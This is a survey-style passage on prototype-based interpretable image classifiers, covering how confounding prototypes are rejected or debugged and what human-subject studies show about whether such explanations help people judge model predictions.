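The highlighted pixels are the top 5% of a prototype's enlarged activation map, or about 2,500 pixels. If about 1,030 of them lie on the marked margin, the precision is 41%. A prototype doesn't lose precision by covering only part of the margin, since a few spicules may be enough to identify the type. For VGG-16, the highlighted pixels come from the heat maps of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

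IAIA-BL's training directly discourages highlighting outside the marked areas, so its higher precision is expected. The enlarged maps can leave out pixels that affected a score, so a precision of 94% doesn't rule out some influence from the surrounding tissue. That precision is still a large improvement on ProtoPNet, which put about half of its highlighted pixels outside the lesion.

The explanations can also help a doctor recognise the model's mistakes. In one example, IAIA-BL classified a spiculated lesion as circumscribed, and the explanation highlighted only the smooth part of the margin. A radiologist could see from this that the model had missed the spicules.

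### Rejecting a prototype

In ProtoPNet, deleting a prototype removes its term from every logit. In the earlier example, the clay-coloured sparrow scored 6.997 and Brewer's sparrow scored 3.844. Without the prototype of its head, the clay-coloured sparrow's score would fall to 3.043, and the prediction would change to Brewer's sparrow. The developer can calculate this in advance, but whether the new prediction is better depends on what the prototype was responding to.

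Barnett and colleagues deleted four duplicates from IAIA-BL's 15 prototypes, which lowered the AUROC for margins only from 0.955 to 0.951. Removing prototypes can also correct a model's reasoning. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net to detect fractures and skin cancer. They found prototypes that revealed labelling errors and stray text in X-rays, and disabled the undesired ones.

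Correcting a model through its prototypes works best when each prototype has one clear meaning. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net's users often encounter prototypes whose concept is unclear. If a prototype responds to both spicules and a scanner mark, keeping it preserves the confounder, but deleting it removes useful evidence. An expert can also misjudge a prototype that looks clear, as with one that seemed to show webbed feet but turned out to represent the colour red.

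In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) developed a debugger, ProtoPDebug, to deal with confounders that can return even after a prototype is correctly deleted. In a later version of the paper, they explain that if training continues after the deletion, another prototype can learn the same confounder. Refitting only the classification head prevents this, but a network that relied mainly on the confounder may have no other good prototypes left.

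### ProtoPDebug's list of forbidden patches

ProtoPDebug shows the user the training images that activate each prototype most strongly. When the user rejects a match, the program cuts out the highlighted area and adds its embedding to a list of forbidden patches. Further training then includes

forgetting loss = average over classes of the highest score between a prototype and a forbidden patch.

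With ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula, a prototype at a squared distance of 0.01 from a forbidden patch scores 4.6. Moving it to 0.5 lowers the score to 1.1. The list of forbidden patches applies throughout training, so it also discourages other prototypes from learning the same confounder. A second loss rewards prototypes for staying close to patches the user has approved.

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested this on five bird species from CUB. They added a coloured square to the training photographs of three species, using a different colour for each, and left the test photographs clean. The ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test photographs than a version trained without the squares. With one forbidden example per square, ProtoPDebug matched the version trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL's penalty didn't reach that level even with a mask for every training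 photograph.

A list of forbidden patches is ideal for identical squares, since one example represents them all, while sky and branches vary much more. For a second test, Bontempelli and colleagues chose five species for which the background misled ProtoPNet most. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases the model finds.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after |
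|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The green violetear alone accounts for more than half of the average gain. A version of activation precision that also weights pixels by how strongly they activate rose from 0.68 to 0.88. After the user rejected tree branches for one species, a prototype moved to a new confounder, a chain in the background, which took another round of correction to remove.

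The third test used chest X-rays, with 7,390 negative and 250 COVID-positive images for training and images from other collections for testing. Bontempelli and colleagues rejected only obvious confounders, such as areas outside the body, and F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

The score improved a lot from an extremely poor starting point. If it is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, as in the test with coloured squares, a model that called all 1,744 test images positive would score 0.26, and ProtoPNet did label far too many images positive. Tossing a coin would score about 0.49, so the corrected model isn't much better than chance. Removing visible confounders evidently didn't give the model the medical features it needed for a diagnosis.

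ProtoPDebug's experiments also skipped projection because it tended to move prototypes back towards confounders. The corrected prototypes therefore need not match any training patch exactly. The backbone stayed frozen, so it could still represent the confounders even when the prototypes avoided them.

### Choosing among equally good heads

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, try to avoid retraining altogether. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and describes all the classification heads whose training loss is close to the minimum. If *w*\* contains the best weights and *H* the second derivatives of the loss, these are approximately the weights *w* with

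½ (*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w*\*) ≤ allowed increase in loss.

This region is an ellipsoid. To reject a prototype, the method searches for the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If no such part exists, it reports that the prototype can't be removed within the allowed loss.

Suppose two prototypes each have a weight of 1, and *H* has ones on the diagonal and *c* elsewhere. Removing one prototype and adjusting the other's weight raises the loss by (1 − *c*²)/2. If the prototypes provide unrelated evidence and *c* is 0, the loss rises by 0.5. If they are nearly interchangeable and *c* is 0.9, the loss rises by only 0.095, because the remaining prototype can largely replace the one removed. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird models, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, although the two were fairly different.

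They make the calculation practical by letting each prototype count only towards its own class. For 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, this shrinks *H* from 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. (The paper gives 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.) Computing the set took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of backbone and dataset, and test accuracy held up as they removed up to 100 random prototypes.

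Deleting random prototypes and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy, but this is an easy case because most random prototypes aren't confounders that the model depends on. Proto-RSet guarantees performance on the training data, where a confounder is useful, so it might report that the prototype of a coloured square is indispensable. The developer can then add random training patches as new prototypes and compute the set again, but this helps only if the backbone represents the bird's real features well enough.

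### PCX: flagging unusual predictions

Post-hoc methods can find many of the same faults in an ordinary network. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) proposes Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which looks for typical ways a trained model arrives at each class. For every training image, PCX computes how much each channel of a chosen layer contributed to the prediction. It treats each channel as a concept, so the result is a vector of concept relevances.

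PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class, dividing them into clusters that each have a centre and a spread. Each centre is a prototype, shown to the user as the closest training image. For a new prediction, PCX computes the likelihood under the mixture for its class. A low likelihood means the prediction lies far from all the class's prototypes, given their spread.

Suppose a typical flamingo has relevances of 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red colour and 0.2 for water. A new photograph has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so the model relied less on the colour and more on the water than usual. If each relevance has a standard deviation of 0.1 and varies independently, the photograph's log-likelihood is 9 lower than the prototype's. The method can flag the photograph and show which concepts made it unusual.

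Relevances work better for this than activations, much as contributions did in twin systems. Dreyer and colleagues tested how well the likelihood separates a class from similar ones, such as other cats. The area under the curve was 71% to 83% with relevances, depending on the network, and 56% to 61% with average activations. When bird classifiers received images from unrelated datasets, PCX averaged 98.0% on the same measure, compared with 92.0% for a method based on the network's highest predicted probability. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, an existing method that uses the logits did slightly better than PCX.

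The prototypes revealed several faults in ImageNet. For "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark across the image. Other prototypes showed tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". A group of outliers in the carton class showed cats sitting in boxes, and the model used the cats as evidence for cartons.

An outlier score alone would miss the watermark, because watermarked cartons are typical of the class. Someone has to look at the prototype and recognise the problem. The same weakness appeared when the model misclassified a blurry picture as a Windsor tie. PCX did not flag the prediction, because many of the training images for that class were also blurry.

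Deleting the carton prototype wouldn't fix the fault, because the network doesn't use PCX's prototypes to make its predictions. A developer could instead clean the training images and retrain the network, or suppress the channels that respond to the watermark, though suppressing them may also worsen predictions for other classes that use them. Having a person review flagged predictions would be simpler, but it wouldn't catch the watermarked cartons.

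### Recent medical evaluations

Newer medical studies still find poor prototypes, even in models with competitive accuracy. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared three prototype models with three black boxes on mammograms, and one of the black boxes, an ordinary ConvNeXt, was more accurate than all the prototype models. Using expert annotations from a public dataset, the study also found that the prototype models had irrelevant and impure prototypes, covered too few kinds of abnormality, and did not locate the relevant regions accurately enough. IAIA-BL's penalty addresses the location problem, but many datasets lack the markings it needs.

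Results on birds don't always carry over to medical images either. PIP-Net's fine grid may help it isolate a beak, but *PiPViT* (2025) attributes PIP-Net's large drop in performance on a difficult set of retinal scans to that grid. The affected areas in these scans can be much larger than a grid cell. PiPViT's own model, which uses a vision transformer, did better, but an ordinary Swin Transformer still beat it by 3.1% on average across four datasets.

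Some researchers ask doctors to judge the prototypes directly, usually on a small sample. For *PIPNet3D* (2024), two radiologists assessed 35 prototypes from a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. For *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist with 16 years of experience reviewed a ProtoPNet's explanations for 30 randomly chosen breast images, half of them malignant.

In *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (2024), two radiologists saw the three closest prototypes for each spinal image, and both generally found them relevant. However, an image counted as a success if at least two of the three were relevant, so the score could be perfect even if one prototype per image was irrelevant.

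In *ProtoSSL* (2026), which uses recordings of the heart's electrical activity, participants first judge whether a prototype is a good example of the diagnosis, and then whether it convincingly matches the patient's recording. These judgments can differ because a textbook example can match the patient's recording poorly, and a prototype can resemble the recording even when both are poor examples of the disease.

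## What people can do with these explanations

The medical studies mostly asked experts whether they approved of the prototypes. But someone can approve of an explanation and still be unable to use it to predict the network's answer, notice a wrong answer or make a better decision. Each of these abilities needs its own test, and a method that does well on one may do badly on another.

### HIVE's two tasks

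Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, compared Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree across 19 online studies with 50 participants each. Grad-CAM draws post-hoc heat maps. BagNet also shows a heat map but is interpretable by design, because each class score is the sum of the values in that class's map. ProtoTree has a prototype at every fork of a decision tree. A photograph follows one branch if it contains a match and the other if it doesn't, until it reaches a leaf that stands for a species.

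The full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so for ProtoPNet, participants saw the matching pictures without most of the technical details. ProtoTree's tree has 511 forks, and a path to a species passes through up to ten of them. Participants saw the network's choices at all but the last two forks on the path and made those two choices themselves.

In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Both tasks hid the species names to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. These are the results on CUB, with the distinction task limited to photographs that the network had classified correctly:

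| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the correct species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But they had no group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the misplaced trust came from the explanations.

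Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted the smallest share of wrong predictions, 13.6 percentage points less than those who saw Grad-CAM's. Participants varied so much that this gap is only about twice its standard error. In the distinction task, participants did much better with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet.

Participants who saw heat maps also had to say which species the network had predicted, and their answers help to explain Grad-CAM's success. When the network was right, the two questions had the same answer, and Grad-CAM's participants scored about the same on both (71.2% and 69.2%). When it was wrong, 53.6% of their answers identified the network's choice, but only 26.4% identified the correct species, about what guessing would achieve. People seem to have learned from the heat maps what the network had chosen, but not whether it was right. Kim, Meister and colleagues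 did not run this comparison for ProtoPNet.

ProtoTree's low score of 33.8% measures something different again, because participants had to agree with the network at both remaining forks. If agreement was equally likely at each fork and independent between them, participants agreed about 58% of the time at each one, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree, so their difficulty was probably in judging whether a prototype was present.

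People still liked having explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", but the rating fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores on the task.

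### Similarity ratings

Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to its match. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06).

The evidence for a gap between human and model similarity in ProtoPNet is weaker than Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude. They report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 for the two tasks, neither statistically significant. The negative sign seems to indicate agreement here, presumably because the best match has rank 1. The reported p-values fit a calculation with only ten data points, perhaps one average for each of the ten ranks. With so few points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 to be significant, so −0.52 is compatible with a fair amount of agreement.

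### Recognising the prototype, the match and the decision

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised HIVE for hiding the similarity scores and for using fine-grained rating scales, which different people interpret differently. They also objected to marking prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird even when the network responded only to the background. They instead outlined the strongly activated area and asked simpler questions.

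Researchers trained six part-prototype networks with a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, Stanford Cars and ImageNet images of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. One, SPARROW, is a version of ProtoPNet whose training penalises similarity between prototypes. They compared these networks with ACE, a post-hoc method that cuts images into segments and groups the segments by their embeddings in a trained classifier.

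In the first experiment, online workers saw pairs of prototypes and chose the ones whose marked area would be a good reason to call something a bird, a car or a lion. In the second, they saw prototypes next to their matches in new photographs and chose the pairs that showed similar things. They could also answer "both" or "none" in these two experiments. In the third, they saw a network's ten strongest matches for a photograph, each with its relative strength and a number standing for its class, and guessed which class the network had predicted.

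| Model | Acceptable prototypes | Similar-looking matches | Correctly guessed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Even TesNet, whose prototypes almost everyone found acceptable, produced matches that looked similar less than half of the time. This is much clearer evidence of a gap between network and human similarity than HIVE's correlations, and it agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues found by altering photographs. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a network can classify photographs correctly as long as each one is closer to the right class's prototypes than to any others, even if the match looks poor. On the animal photographs, TesNet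 reached about 88% accuracy with seven prototypes, one per class, but the matches looked very unlike their prototypes.

People correctly guessed 96% of ProtoPNet's predictions, though they found only 40% of its matches similar. They could do this without looking at the pictures, because each match came with a class number and they could pick the number that appeared most often near the top of the list. The third experiment therefore shows that people can work out a prediction from a list of class numbers. ProtoPool did badly because its prototypes belong to several species, and each match came with three class numbers.

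The third experiment also used only photographs for which the network's prediction stayed the same when all but its ten strongest prototypes were removed. On CUB, this was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's predictions, and of 39% when 100 of its 202 prototypes were kept. The 48.8% in the table thus comes from the easiest of ProtoPool's decisions. Even this filter is less strict than the guarantees in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*.

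### Neighbours compared with heat maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject the labels that a ResNet-34 gave to photographs. About half of them worked with ImageNet and the others with 120 breeds of dog. One group saw only the label and the network's confidence in it. Other groups also saw a heat map or the three training images of the predicted class that were closest by embedding distance. Each group had at least 30 people. The table shows results for three of the five conditions on unaltered photographs, half of which the network had misclassified.

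| Shown with the label | ImageNet, accepted correct | ImageNet, rejected wrong | Dogs, accepted correct | Dogs, rejected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Confidence and neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped people accept correct labels and reject wrong ones. When the network mislabels a bird as a lorikeet, for example, the neighbours show the blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks. With dogs, the neighbours often show a breed that looks almost identical to the right one, so they make a wrong label more convincing.

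The test also included photographs with small alterations designed to fool the network. Counting these, overall accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% with neighbours and 72.4% with confidence alone. On dogs, neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, a statistically significant drop. In a further test of 11 machine-learning researchers, those shown neighbours also scored higher than those shown Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%), but the groups had only six and five people.

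The result for dogs depends on how often the network is wrong. In practice, most of its labels are correct, and seeing neighbours makes people more willing to accept them. The network classified 71% of the photographs in the dog dataset correctly with high confidence. People accepted 97.5% of the labels on these photographs with neighbours and 86.7% without. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen weighted the answers by how common each type of photograph is, the neighbours group scored highest, at 82.9%. An automatic rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence would score 81.1%.

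### Showing the matching patches

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents classifiers that also show which parts of similar training images match the input. CHM-Corr finds the 50 training images closest to the input, reranks them by the similarity of their five best-matching pairs of patches, and predicts the most common label among the top 20. Study participants saw up to five of these images, with boxes around the matching patches. EMD-Corr works similarly but matches the patches differently. Both classifiers use an already trained backbone, but the examples determine the prediction.

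The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each method and dataset. They again accepted or rejected labels, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (ResNet-50) | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| CHM-Corr without boxes | 77.6% | 65.7% |

On ImageNet, people did best without any explanation. This doesn't prove that the explanations did harm, because each classifier's group judged different photographs and different mistakes, and ResNet-50's errors may have been easier to spot. Comparing explanations with and without boxes is fairer, because both groups saw the same kind of explanation from the same classifier. The boxes raised accuracy by a statistically significant 4 points on birds but made no real difference on ImageNet. Pointing out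 details seems to help when people don't know where to look.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also estimated the accuracy of having the network handle the photographs it was confident about and people handle the rest. On ImageNet, this was 2.5 points more accurate than the network alone, whether people saw CHM-Corr's explanations or none, so the gain came from dividing the work. On CUB, the average gain across four classifiers was 0.02 points.

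### Neighbours from competing classes

If all the neighbours come from the predicted class, users can't see that another species would match just as well. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore takes the closest training image from each of the most probable classes. According to *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), earlier research on case-based reasoning similarly found that examples near the boundary between classes are often more informative to people than the closest ones.

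The first use of the neighbours is to improve the classifier's predictions. A second network scores how similar the input is to the neighbour from each class, and the method multiplies each score by the classifier's original probability for that class. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on CUB from 85.8% to 88.6% without retraining the network, although predictions took about seven times as long.

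Nguyen, Chen and colleagues then tested the explanations on 60 people, who each judged 30 of the improved classifier's predictions. Of these people, 33 saw five examples of the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one example from each of the five most probable species. Overall accuracy was 54.6% for the first group and 64.6% for the second. The study had no group without explanations.

As in the earlier studies, about half of the predictions in this test were wrong, far more than normal for the classifier. The next table shows what the answers on CUB would mean at each classifier's usual error rate. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates and the classifier's test accuracy.

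| Shown to participants | Accepted correct | Rejected wrong | Right decisions at the usual error rate | If people accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2022 study* | | | | |
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 83% | 86% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 87% | 85% |
| CHM-Corr | 86.0% | 53.5% | 81% | 83% |
| *2023 study* | | | | |
| Examples of the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 83% | 89% |
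| One example from each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 76% | 89% |

In both studies, the ranking would reverse at the usual error rate. CHM-Corr and the examples from five species did best when half of the predictions were wrong, but at the usual rate they would lead to the fewest right decisions because they make people reject too many correct predictions. These are rough estimates, since people who knew that errors were rare would probably accept more predictions.

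Whether the extra doubt is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 predictions by the 2023 classifier, examples from five species would help people catch about three more errors but also make them reject about ten more correct answers. A doctor who can cheaply order a second test might accept that trade, but someone sorting holiday photographs would find it a nuisance. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues warn that lower confidence could harm decisions when time is short.

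### Newer studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure approval or perceived quality. In *ProDG*, participants rated explanations from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. In *Personalized Interpretability*, participants judged whether a prototype's patches showed a single concept. If not, they sorted the patches into two groups and judged whether the resulting prototypes were more consistent. Splitting prototypes this way can make them easier to name, but users who can name them won't necessarily notice more errors.

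Other studies test whether people can predict part of what the model does. Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 people a prototype next to a new image with four marked regions and asked them to pick the region where the model had located the prototype. This tests a match's meaning more directly than asking people to guess the predicted class, because there are no class numbers to count. It doesn't test whether people can tell when the match leads to a wrong prediction.

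*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests prototype explanations of a program that drives a simulated racing car. Two groups of 25 people used prototypes to anticipate the program's actions in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The paper reports that prototypes helped people foresee failures but did not raise their overall confidence. This combination is useful because a good explanation of an unreliable system should not make people trust the system more.

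### Why the results don't rank the two families

The results come from different tasks, and even the same task can be set up differently in different studies. In HIVE, people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations rejected 46.4% of wrong predictions, while people who saw nearest neighbours in the 2022 study rejected 33.2%. But HIVE hid the species names, whereas the 2022 study showed the name, the network's confidence and six sample photographs of the species. It also admitted only people who had passed a practice test. The classifiers also made different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

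The comparison of EPIC with ProtoPNet has the same weakness, because the two groups of participants judged different networks. Davoodi and colleagues tested one post-hoc method, ACE, and several part-prototype networks in the same experiments. ACE ranked near the bottom for acceptable prototypes and last for similarity. But its "matches" were two patches from the same group of training segments, and no classifier had used them to label a new photograph. One such method can't represent post-hoc methods in general.

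Some of the differences also have little to do with whether the prototypes are chosen after training or built into the model. The neighbour studies show whole photographs and ProtoPNet shows parts, so a difference in accuracy could come from the size of the pictures. CHM-Corr's boxes helped people on CUB, and a post-hoc method could show similar boxes without changing the classifier.

A fairer experiment would use the same trained ProtoPNet for all participants. One group would see its part-prototypes, another would see the closest training photographs in its embedding, and a third would see only the prediction. Because all three groups would judge the same predictions, differences between them would come from the explanations. To compare pre-hoc and post-hoc methods as complete systems, researchers would also need to test the black-box counterpart with its own post-hoc explanations, and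 let each classifier make errors at its normal rate. A pre-hoc model might help people catch more errors but still lead to worse decisions overall if it makes more errors itself.
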